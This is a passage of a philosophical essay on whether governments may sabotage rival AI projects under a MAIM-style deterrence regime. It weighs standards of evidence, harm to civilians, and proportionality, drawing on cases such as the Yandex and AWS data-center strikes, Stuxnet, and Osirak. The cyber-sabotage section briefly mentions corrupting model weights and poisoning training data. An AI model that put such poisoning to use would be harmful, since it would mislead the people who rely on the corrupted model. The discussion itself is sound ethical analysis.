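Dipert's standard need not forbid all sabotage, even though nobody is nearly certain that a superintelligence would escape control. A government should be nearly certain that a project exists and is taking the dangerous step, but the risk that the step ends in catastrophe can be far below certainty, provided that the estimate rests on evidence. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder and points it at a stranger's head. A bystander may knock the gun away although there is only one chance in six that it will fire. He has to be sure only that the gun is real and that the man is doing what he seems to be doing. When the fear is of domination, the government must also establish the rival's intentions, and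 Dipert's standard applies in full.

### What outsiders can learn about a project

A government considering sabotage has to find out whether a project exists, what its AI can do, and how near it is to a dangerous step, such as fully automated AI research. If the government is 90 percent sure of each answer, assuming the earlier ones are right, it is only about 73 percent sure of all three (0.9³). To be 90 percent sure of all three, it would have to be nearly 97 percent sure of each.

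The easiest thing to establish is that a project exists. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so big and hot that they are hard to put underground. They add that security at most AI companies is lax enough for a capable state to obtain their information. Wildeford and Delaney, however, warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers may learn to conceal the work or spread it over many sites. For the moment, large projects are hard to hide, but a building reveals little about what is running inside it, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions.

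Judging what the AI can do is harder. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's analysis of MAIM, notes that even developers have been unable to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A model can also improve a lot after its main training, as developers refine it and give it tools. A company that only wants a better programming assistant may end up with a model that is also better at AI research. A foreign government has to follow all this from a distance, partly by interpreting spies' reports of the developers' own impressions.

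How close a project is to a dangerous step may be the hardest thing to know. Wildeford and Delaney contrast AI with nuclear attack, where a missile launch is unmistakable and everyone knows it calls for a response. AI research becomes automated gradually, which Abecassis compares to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a war. AIs at a company might write the code and run the experiments while a few people approve the results. Whether this counts as fully automated research depends on how carefully those people read what they approve, which satellites can't detect. Abecassis also worries that the last stage could go too fast for anyone to notice and respond. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic of MAIM, raised similar concerns about poor visibility and sudden jumps in capability in the online magazine *AI Frontiers*.

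Hendrycks and Khoja replied in the same magazine, which Hendrycks edits. They say that MAIM does set a red line at fully automated AI research, and that most projections leave months or years between crossing it and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, but have never specified how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Much of the law also relies on vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold like "AGI" would have too little meaning to guide anyone, but they expect governments to clarify their red lines by talking to each other. They also argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

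Much of this is plausible as an account of how deterrence can work, but it is less convincing as a defense of force. Attacking a power grid is wrong wherever the line falls, so the attacker has little reason to complain that the line was blurry. AI research, by contrast, is ordinary, lawful work, and the people who do it need to know which part of it another country intends to stop. "Reasonable" works as a legal standard because judges hear both sides and build up precedents, and no judge will hear a dispute over a red line before the sabotage. A race would tempt governments to act on bad evidence even without MAIM, but that does not excuse a government that does so.

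Two steps in the case for MAIM weaken the standard of evidence further. Its backers hope that the threat of sabotage will push rivals to accept inspections, which would then show whether sabotage is warranted. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state would have to make the threat before it had the evidence to justify it. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that if a rival protects its projects and is undeterred by smaller acts of sabotage and demands for openness, others will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But a government without such intentions would also have good reason to protect its projects if it expected unjust sabotage, so protection is weak evidence of belligerence.

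### A Chinese ship and Iraq's missing weapons

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode on September 18 in a CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

*AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* (Menon, 2026) recounts how an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii asked a chatbot to examine intelligence related to the cargo manifest of a ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated across the military.

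Four people familiar with the episode told CNN the military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said military planes were already in the air. According to the CNN story, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), officials looked into the report more closely only just before the operation. They found that the analyst had written it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they called the operation off. One of the four said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

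This account depends on anonymous sources. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, whether the cargo posed any threat or which AI system the analyst had used. The command and the Pentagon declined to comment, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked that inspectors general have unrestricted access to investigate. IANS reported on their letter in *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) and cautioned that nothing the senators had released independently confirmed the failure.

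If the account is right, the report failed Dipert's tests. Nobody seems to have looked hard for contrary evidence until the planes were in the air. Readers could not ask how often this kind of source had been right, because the standard format hid what the source was. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that all of this happened under direct human supervision. That supervision failed until someone went back to the underlying material. A ship's cargo is also comparatively easy to check, since a boarding party can open the crates, but no similar inspection would show how close a project is to superintelligence.

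Before invading Iraq in March 2003, the Bush administration argued publicly for months that the country had weapons of mass destruction. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the evidence to the United Nations Security Council that February. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons rested largely on one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. After the invasion, Iraq proved to have no weapons of mass destruction and no facilities that could have produced them quickly.

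A well-supported belief can be false, so Dipert does not think the error alone proves that the administration had too little evidence. He thinks it was reasonable to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons, as several of Saddam Hussein's own commanders did. But he doubts that chemical weapons were a grave enough threat to justify a preventive war, and he thinks the evidence for biological and nuclear weapons almost certainly fell short. The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" covered all three, so strong evidence for the least dangerous kind could seem to support claims about the others. The term "frontier AI" could mislead people in the same way. Proof that a rival has enormous data centers and excellent models does not show that it has automated its research, so a government should have separate evidence for each claim.

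In both cases, a weak source gained authority as it moved up the chain of command. Officials had months to catch the mistake on Iraq but did not, and Dipert suggests this was partly because intelligence agencies tend toward conformity. The ship report nearly led to an armed boarding before anyone checked it. Officials deciding whether to sabotage an AI project could have evidence as ambiguous as the evidence on Iraq and, if the project is moving fast, little time to recheck it.

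A third party that wanted the United States and China to attack each other's projects could also forge the evidence. Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned in August that simple AI tools let hostile actors undermine leaders' confidence in digital information.

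### Notice, reply and review

A government that may be wrong owes its rival a line that the rival can recognize. Even a line that nobody agreed to gives people a chance to stop before anyone harms them. It works best if both sides can observe what it covers. Abecassis suggests drawing it much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. It is easy to see when someone crosses such a line, but the line would forbid much harmless work and delay some of the benefits of AI, so using force against someone merely for crossing it is harder to justify. A line closer to the danger would forbid less, but outsiders could barely tell whether a project had crossed it.

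If a government states exactly what evidence would lead it to carry out its threat, it reveals what its spies can detect and tells a dishonest rival what to hide. The rival government may also not know what its own companies are doing, because they keep secrets from it.

The rival should also have a chance to answer the accusation. If American officials had asked the Chinese government about the ship, they might have learned that the report was wrong, or at least had a reason to reread it. The accuser should say in advance what would satisfy it, because asking is not enough if it will accept no answer. In December 2002 Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages denying that it had the weapons, and the Bush administration did not believe it.

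To answer an accusation, the accused may have to reveal its own secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes how this has hampered arms control. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests. An AI developer asked to prove that its research is not automated would have to show a competitor how it does its research.

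The accuser also wants secrecy, because a warned developer can move its work and fix its security. Covert sabotage may be the gentlest way to damage a project, but it gives the victim the least opportunity to reply. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a rival can learn from early acts of sabotage that it has crossed a line, but a victim that mistakes the damage for an accident learns nothing. It would be better to warn the rival privately, well in advance, about the kind of conduct that would bring a response, without disclosing any operation.

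Finally, people with no stake in the conclusion should review the evidence. Dipert gives this role to allies, arguing that a government probably has too little evidence if it cannot persuade like-minded countries, preferably ones with their own intelligence services. He thinks the support of Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland probably met this condition for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which suggests that the condition is too weak. Allies who rely on the same informant add no new evidence by agreeing. Reviewers need to see the original sources and have the authority to stop an operation.

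The Pentagon has been short of staff even for more routine oversight. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026. Officials cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* (2026) said that different parts of the government were using different AI tools under different safety standards.

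Review conflicts with secrecy because every additional reader could leak. Governments have sometimes accepted that risk. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which Dipert treats as a preventive use of force, the United States said which missiles had to be removed, gave the Soviet Union time to reply and showed its aerial photographs to the Security Council. Dipert calls the intelligence excellent, though he is unsure whether the American blockade was justified, since the Soviet Union could be deterred and diplomatic options remained. A photograph could not show as convincingly that a company had automated its AI research. To prove that, a government might have to reveal an informant or a hole in the company's security, and lose that source of intelligence as a result.

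A small panel of outsiders with security clearances might be enough to check the evidence for a cyber intrusion whose damage the victim can repair. A missile strike calls for much more, including allies who have checked the evidence against their own. A government that cannot show its evidence to anyone outside its chain of command should not bomb a data center. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding the evidence behind a strike, because the whole world will know about the strike and ask for the reasons.

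## Who would be harmed

A government that sabotages a rival's AI project can hurt people who have nothing to do with it, even if its evidence about the project is excellent. The requirement of discrimination, which is to distinguish legitimate targets from civilians, is harder to satisfy with AI projects than with armies. The computers that train a model may sit next to the ones that hold a bank's accounts, whereas a tank carries little besides soldiers.

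### Which buildings are targets

Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), an army may attack an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. An army may therefore attack a shell factory even if it is privately owned, and probably a commercial data center that guides the enemy's drones. But the test presupposes a war. In peacetime there is no military action for a data center to contribute to, so a frontier AI project is a civilian object.

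A defender of sabotage therefore has to argue by analogy that the data center is a legitimate target because it contributes to the danger that would justify force, such as a loss of control. The analogy is reasonable, but it covers only the machines that do the dangerous work, not the developer's other data centers or the office that sells its chatbot. In war, the United States also treats some industries that pay for the fighting, such as oil exports, as legitimate targets. Many lawyers elsewhere reject this. Applied to AI, the American view would make every profitable part of a rival's technology industry a target, since the profits pay for the research.

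Hendrycks and colleagues name "nearby power plants" as possible targets of overt cyberattacks, and their example escalation ladder puts physical attacks on power plants and data centers on the same rung. These attacks should be ranked separately because, although a gas turbine that supplies only the data center is part of the project, a plant on the public grid also supplies homes, water pumps and hospitals. Large data centers usually have backup generators and most homes do not, so an attack on the plant could black out a town while the training run continued.

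Some data centers serve hospitals and banks as well as model training. Training a model in one part of a building does not make the hospital's records in another part a legitimate target morally, just as renting one apartment to a bomb maker does not turn the whole block into a bomb factory. Lawyers, by contrast, often treat any building with a real military use as a target, and only then ask whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. If a saboteur can disable the training machines alone, it hardly matters that they share a building with civilian services, but if he can't, everything the hospital and the bank lose counts against the attack. If he doesn't know what a building is used for, he should presume that it is civilian, as Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for homes and schools.

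### Engineers

An engineer whose project endangers the world may be liable to lose her work, but that does not make her a legitimate target. Under the laws of war, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and designing weapons does not normally count. The International Committee of the Red Cross confirmed this in its 2009 guidance, but noted that some experts had doubts about extreme cases, such as the nuclear scientists of the Second World War, whose knowledge might have decided the outcome. Leading AI researchers are obvious candidates for such an exception today.

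Some governments have targeted nuclear scientists in rival states. In November 2020 an attack widely attributed to Israel killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's nuclear weapons work, and in June 2025 Israel killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists.

Walzer's treatment of munitions workers is a better guide. He thinks an army may attack them in the factory, where they are making what soldiers need to fight, but not at home. An AI engineer can do much of her job at home. If her skills alone made her a target, she would be one even when she was with her family and not working, and so would thousands of colleagues who know much of what she knows.

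*Superintelligence Strategy* does not suggest killing a rival project's staff, but its examples of covert sabotage include "extorted insiders" who tamper with a model or its training data. Extortion still targets people. A technician whom a foreign agency blackmails into sabotaging her employer's work has a serious complaint even if she was never in physical danger, and she may also go to prison.

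A saboteur who wants to destroy only the machines can try to make sure that nobody is near them. The Protocol requires attackers to give effective warning when circumstances permit, and a data center is well suited to a warning. The developer might use the time to copy its files to another site, but it could not move the thousands of chips it needs to continue.

### Harm aimed at and harm foreseen

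Bombing a data center knowing that a guard may die differs somewhat from setting out to kill the guard. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century, explains the difference. It holds that a person may sometimes cause, as a side effect, a harm that would be wrong to cause on purpose. The act must be permissible in itself, the person must not intend the harm as an end or as a means, and the good must outweigh the harm.

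Walzer illustrates the doctrine with the Allied attacks on a plant at Vemork in Norway, which made heavy water for German atomic research. The British sent commandos rather than bomb it. The first group died. The second, in February 1943, destroyed the equipment without killing anybody. When the Germans got the plant running again, American bombers attacked it, and about twenty Norwegian civilians died. Nobody had aimed at them, and the raid would have worked just as well if they had been elsewhere. Walzer argues that attackers must try to prevent such deaths, not merely avoid wanting them, and must accept some risk to themselves in doing so, as the commandos did.

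Harm to bystanders is a means rather than a side effect if the plan would fail without it. A saboteur who ruins a training run still succeeds if the hospital in the same building has good backups. One who blacks out a city so that its citizens will demand an end to the project needs them to suffer. At the top of the escalation ladder, Hendrycks and colleagues mention "threatening non-AI assets". If civilians depend on those assets to live, double effect rules the attack out, whatever good it might do.

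Philosophers disagree about whether intended deaths can be clearly distinguished from foreseen ones. Jonathan Bennett imagined a bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale but claims not to intend their deaths, since he needs them only to seem dead until the war is over. An agency that assassinates engineers could similarly say that it only wanted them absent from work. Warren Quinn proposed asking instead whether the attacker deliberately involves people in something because involving them serves his purpose. By that test, the assassin differs from someone who bombs an AI data center, even if both know that an engineer will die, because only the assassin uses the engineer's involvement to achieve his goal.

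Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon make a deeper objection. Suppose two pilots drop identical bombs on identical factories and kill the same number of neighbors, but one of them secretly hoped the neighbors would die. It seems odd that only the other pilot was allowed to do it. Scanlon concludes that an intention usually matters to how we judge the person, not to whether the act is permissible.

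Even if this objection holds, intentions matter in practice when judging a policy of sabotage. Officials who want the public to suffer will choose the busiest hour and hit the backup site as well, while those who see the suffering as an unwanted side effect will look for ways to avoid it. An outsider who has seen the target list can often tell whether the officials who drew it up wanted the public to suffer.

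### Amazon in March, Yandex in October

Two sets of attacks in 2026 showed the effects of striking data centers. In March, soon after the Iran war began, Iranian drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to put out the fires did more damage.

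Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that AWS's Bahrain region was still effectively offline six months after the strikes. In the Emirates, AWS gave up on restoring data that customers had stored only in one of its three zones. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or copying data they could still reach. Haranas mentions no casualties and does not name the customers whose services failed. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military.

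Between October 8 and 11, Ukrainian drones hit three of the six data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, reports that the sites at Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely and that the one at Kaluga lost part of its equipment. The Sasovo strike injured no one, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). According to *Удар по дата-центру Яндекса в Калузі* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary, Yandex reported no injuries at the Kaluga site, but the governor said that the night's attack had hurt nine people in the region.

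When Ukrainian drones struck Yandex data centers, people far away lost services they relied on. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Yandex's network connectivity fell to about 70 percent of normal on the first day. *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (Meduza, 2026) lists failures in Yandex's mail, payment, file storage and taxi services, and problems at news sites, Pulkovo airport in St. Petersburg and services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. One customer of the payment service had no money for food. In Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, people could not order taxis or meals.

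Some of the disruption lasted for weeks, and Yandex had still not restored normal service on October 12. Its file storage service, Disk, had recovered its main functions and 99.55 percent of its data by November 19, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026), and Vedomosti reported 99.99 percent on December 2. Yandex told business customers of Yandex Cloud that 2.84 percent of their data was permanently lost, which Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data. Experts expected replacing the damaged equipment to take about six months.

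The drones hit the buildings that housed the three supercomputers Yandex uses to train AI. By late October the company had moved all three to a new location, which suggests that much of the equipment was worth moving, though some may have been damaged. The attacks left people unable to pay for groceries, but they may have done less harm to the computers a saboteur would target.

These attacks were acts of war, so they are poor evidence about some of what matters in peacetime. Kyiv called its strikes retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, and Benson places them in a campaign to weaken Russia's economy. The disruption may have been part of the purpose, whereas a saboteur who wanted only to stop a training run could choose the building and method more carefully. The attacks also do not show whether strikes would stop a frontier project, because Russia is years behind the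 leaders in AI. Because the wars had already begun, the attacks also cannot show whether a peacetime strike might start one, which is its greatest danger.

The drone strikes are better evidence of how widely the harm spreads. The services failed because of how they depended on the buildings, and would have failed in the same way in peacetime. A count of casualties at the site would have missed nearly everyone affected.

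### Moving data centers away from people

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to put large AI data centers in remote areas, as the superpowers did with missile silos, to keep cities out of the crossfire. This would protect people who would otherwise live near a data center, because a missile that missed its target in the desert would hit empty land.

It would not help customers, who can be a thousand miles away. A site outside the big cities is not necessarily isolated, either. The Sasovo data center stands inside a machine-tool plant, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026), so factory workers share the danger. Drones and falling debris can also injure people along the route to the target, as happened to nine people in the Kaluga region.

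Building data centers in remote places also makes attacking them more tempting, because fewer deaths would cause less outrage. Supporters of MAIM may welcome that, since it makes the threat easier to believe. But a strike that kills nobody could still bring retaliation against cities, whose residents would then have gained little from the data center's remote location.

Owners who have been attacked seem to prefer other precautions. Yandex is spreading its cloud computing over new, separate sites, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). It keeps some of them secret, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. The Emirates are considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to agree not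 to fortify data centers, because fortification would weaken deterrence. It could also make an attack deadlier, since the attacker would need bigger weapons to destroy a bunker and more strikes to destroy scattered sites.

### Keeping the dangerous work separate

The other proposal is to keep consumer services out of the buildings where dangerous projects run, and to let rivals verify the separation. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that inspections would spare data centers that only serve customers. They suggest that an AI could inspect a site and report only whether it was making dangerous new models, without revealing the developer's secrets. At present, both kinds of work often take place in the same building. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that two of the Yandex sites handled both everyday cloud services and AI.

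The line would have to separate computers reserved for AI research from all the others. Separating training from use would not work, because MAIM's red line is fully automated AI research, and that research involves using trained models. They write code and plan experiments, much as other models answer customers' questions. Inspectors would have to make sure that researchers did not use the computers that serve customers, even temporarily.

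Developers also have a reason to resist separating their projects from civilian services. An attack on a project is harder to justify if the same building holds a hospital's records, so sharing the building protects the project. The Protocol forbids a warring state to use civilians as shields and requires it to keep targets away from them where it can. A developer who took in the hospital's records for protection would bear much of the blame if an attack harmed patients, but the patients would still be entitled to protection. Since separation exposes the project, its government will want something in return, such as a promise not to attack any other data center. Negotiation is more likely than a threat to produce such an agreement.

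Hospitals and banks can prepare now by keeping copies of their data and spare computing capacity in another region, as many AWS customers in the Gulf evidently did. Backups alone prevent permanent data loss but not an outage, and even a few hours without records can be dangerous in a hospital.

### Whether cyber sabotage is cleaner

Hendrycks and colleagues favor cyberattacks partly because they could make strikes unnecessary. Hackers could corrupt a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, or disrupt the software that deals with faulty chips. Such an attack need not hurt anyone nearby, and at its best it resembles the commando raid on Vemork more than the bombing.

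But sabotage code can spread beyond its target. Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian centrifuges and that Hendrycks and colleagues use as their model of covert sabotage, had infected about 100,000 computers by late 2010. It did little harm to most of them because its makers had designed it to act only on a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. Russian military intelligence put no such limit on NotPetya, which it released in June 2017 through a Ukrainian accounting program. The code spread to the shipping company Maersk, the drugmaker Merck and hospitals in Pennsylvania, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion.

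Other people can also reuse an attacker's tools. NotPetya relied partly on a hacking tool developed by the US National Security Agency, then stolen and published. A month earlier, the WannaCry attack had used the same tool and disrupted about a third of England's public hospital trusts. An agency that wants to be able to break into a rival's data center has to keep the software flaw it plans to use secret, which leaves everyone with the same software exposed until the flaw is fixed.

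People may keep using a sabotaged AI model, a hazard that sabotaged centrifuges did not pose. If hackers degrade a model and the developer does not notice, doctors may end up relying on its advice. Poisoned training data may reach other developers who use the same dataset. Secretly corrupting a powerful AI is also a poor way to address fears of losing control of it, since nobody can be sure that the sabotage will make it weaker rather than just less predictable.

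A saboteur who takes discrimination seriously would therefore use code that cannot spread by itself and acts only on machines he has identified. He would stop the work outright instead of spoiling it unnoticed, and he would leave the cooling system alone unless he was sure that disabling it would not start a fire. These limits rule out tampering with AI chip factories, one of the covert methods that Hendrycks and colleagues list, because a saboteur cannot know whether the faulty chips will go to the rival's project or to a hospital.

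## Weighing the threat and the act

Sabotage that hits only legitimate targets is still disproportionate if it does more harm than it prevents. A government has to apply this test to the threat as well as to the sabotage, and one can pass while the other fails.

### Harm to the liable and harm to others

In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan argues that two limits on defensive harm always apply. Narrow proportionality limits the harm one may do to people who are liable to some harm, and wide proportionality limits the harm one may do to everybody else. Lawyers who write about self-defense usually consider the first, asking whether the defender hurt the attacker too much, while writers on war usually consider the second, asking whether an army hurt too many civilians. McMahan thinks Bernhard Goetz exceeded both limits when he shot four panhandlers in a New York subway car in 1984, because he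 did far too much harm to the panhandlers and also endangered the other passengers.

Wide proportionality is much stricter. A potential victim may kill a torturer to stop the torture, even if death is the greater harm. But harming a bystander requires what McMahan calls a lesser-evil justification, meaning the harm must prevent substantially greater harm to other innocent people. On McMahan's view, an army may not bomb a target to save 20 civilians if the bomb will kill 10 others, because killing people is worse than failing to save them.

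Sometimes both limits apply to one person. Suppose the head of a reckless AI project is morally liable to lose years of work, but the only way to stop the project would also injure her. Her liability covers the lost work but not the injury, so the saboteur needs a lesser-evil justification for the injury, much as he would if she were a passerby. McMahan is unsure whether extra harm to a partly liable person counts for less than the same harm to someone wholly innocent. He worries that if it does, armies will find it easier to justify harming civilians, many of whom bear slight responsibility for what their state does.

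An engineer does little to defend herself by arguing that her own share of the project is too small to make her liable to anything serious. One of McMahan's cases seems to support her argument. A thousand malicious people each press a button that gives the same victim a barely perceptible pain, and together the pains amount to torture. McMahan tentatively thinks that nobody may kill the thousand to save the victim, since each does so little, though he reports that several eminent philosophers disagree. The engineer's share is much larger. If a project with 1,000 engineers has a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people, each engineer's equal share is 80,000 expected deaths. Her sincere belief that the project is safe, if she has one, is a better defense.

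Proportionality in defense also depends on the harm that the defensive act would prevent. McMahan says that an enemy's past harms matter only as evidence of what it will do next. An American official therefore cannot justify striking a Chinese data center by adding up years of stolen trade secrets, which would at most be a reason for punishment. The official also cannot count the strike's benefit to American AI companies. McMahan allows an economic gain to offset an economic loss to the same people, but doubts that it can offset other people's deaths.

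### When the threat works

A farmer warns on a sign that he will shoot trespassers. If everyone stays off his land, the sign has hurt nobody, though it may have frightened a few hikers. If a hiker climbs the fence anyway, shooting him is grossly disproportionate, no matter how many people the sign has kept out.

When a government decides whether to threaten sabotage, the rival may still back down, in which case there will be neither a dangerous project nor any sabotage. Once the rival has crossed the red line, the threat has failed, and the possible benefit of deterring the rival no longer counts. The government then has to compare the harm that sabotage would do with the harm it would still prevent.

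Officials may object that they have to carry out this threat to make the next one believable. That is a real benefit, but they would gain it by making an example of people, which means harming them as a means. McMahan suggests that if it were barely acceptable to kill five people as a side effect of saving 100, killing five as a means might be wrong even to save 300, though not to save 10,000. There may also be no next threat if the project in question is the one that produces superintelligence.

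Even a threat that works has drawbacks. The government making it may mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one and sabotage it. It also has to prepare the sabotage, usually by breaking into the rival's networks. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, points out that spying on a network and getting ready to attack it are technically the same operation, so a mistrustful rival will tend to assume that an intruder is preparing to attack. The rival may then hide its project or speed it up.

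### How much time sabotage buys

Sabotage mostly delays AI projects, because developers can rebuild. A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates that a superpower would lose roughly one to five years if an enemy destroyed its computing hardware.

The model starts from forecasts of how much computing power the United States and China will have, and of how quickly researchers will find ways to do more with the same chips. It uses these to calculate when each country could train a superintelligence, then removes some of the hardware and recalculates.

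Destroying between 50 and 90 percent of a country's existing computing power has little effect, because so much more is on the way. In a simplified example, a country has 100 units of computing power and will receive another 100 over the next year. An attack that destroys 90 units leaves it with 10, but a year later it has 110, more than before the attack.

Attacks on the chip factories have a maximum delay nearly ten times as long. But they work best early, before there is much evidence that the project is dangerous. By the time that evidence exists, the country has already installed most of the chips it needs. Combining the two kinds of attack remains effective for longer. Destroying new data centers as they open works best, but it amounts to a continuing war. An attack in the last year before superintelligence gains no more than three years in any scenario.

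The country under attack can also respond by giving nearly all its remaining computing power to its leading developer. In the model, this almost cancels the effect of a large combined attack. After a weaker attack, the leading developer can end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime, so the attack speeds up the project it was supposed to stop.

These estimates could be wrong in either direction. The model assumes that the rival keeps racing and building on schedule. The delay would be longer if investors refused to pay for data centers that might be bombed and the government did not replace their money. It would also be longer if AI turned out to be less useful for improving AI than the model assumes, since new chips would then matter more. But the model also assumes that the attacks succeed. A multi-year delay would require hitting several dozen well-defended sites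 in a nuclear-armed country, and some of the attacks would probably fail. The model covers only hardware, so it is little help in estimating the effects of cyberattacks that corrupt a developer's work, the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues prefer.

The value of a delay depends on what people do with it. If researchers use three extra years to cut the chance of losing control of AI from 10 percent to 7 percent, the sabotage averts 30 percent of the expected harm from that danger. But an attack gives the rival a reason to move its project into military-run bunkers, where outside safety researchers cannot see it. The chance of losing control might then stay at 10 percent, or rise.

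### The reactor at Osirak

Supporters of preventive strikes often cite Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that it delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, formerly of the US National Security Council, argued that the delay was just long enough to keep Iraq from having a bomb during the 1991 Gulf War.

Reiter disputes this in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. The French had supplied a type of reactor that was poor at making plutonium. Estimates of its potential yearly output ranged from one kilogram (the CIA) to eight (Israel), and even a sophisticated bomb needs about five. French technicians were always on site, and France could have stopped supplying fuel if they had noticed Iraq diverting any. After the attack, Saddam Hussein released his leading nuclear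 physicist from detention and told him to build a bomb in secret. By Reiter's figures, the program grew from 400 scientists to 7,000.

Jeremy Tamsett, whose defense of the raid Reiter considers the best, replies that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, which proved so difficult that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Reiter answers that Iraqi scientists also hadn't solved several other weapon design problems, so Iraq would have had no bomb by then anyway.

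In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) draws on newer Iraqi sources. She agrees that Israel's attack forced Iraq onto a slower technical route, but concludes that it also started a secret weapons program where none had existed, and so helped create the danger Israel wanted to remove. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Reiter, by contrast, writes that Saddam had ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, before the attack. His source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom Saddam's son-in-law, after defecting, called a "professional liar".

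Israel's 1981 bombing of the Iraqi reactor lasted less than two minutes and did little damage beyond the reactor, though it killed a French technician. If it averted nothing, even that harm was disproportionate. But the Israelis could not have known then what Iraqi scientists would reveal decades later.

Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, suggests that the result of an attack depends on how far the target has got. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding is too expensive, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has more invested in doing so. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and counts only three clear cases of limited attacks on nuclear sites: Osirak, the wartime attacks on Vemork and an Israeli strike on Syria in 2007. If the hypothesis holds for AI, it weakens the case for MAIM,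 because the United States and China are the two countries best able to rebuild.

The recent strikes on Iran have produced a similar dispute. Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, estimates that they delayed Iran's nuclear program by three to five years. But according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), Iran may still have enough highly enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing. Both could be true, since the strikes wrecked buildings and the uranium survived. An AI developer's saved copies of a model could similarly survive sabotage.

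### What Stuxnet achieved

The Stuxnet attack on Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz is a closer parallel to most of the sabotage that MAIM threatens. In WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), *New York Times* reporter David Sanger says that officials internally estimated it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. The Forward's *Obama Ordered Cyber Attacks on Iran's Nuclear Program* says that many experts inside and outside the government doubted that estimate. Slayton puts the delay at less than three months and thinks the operation probably cost the United States and Israel more than it cost Iran.

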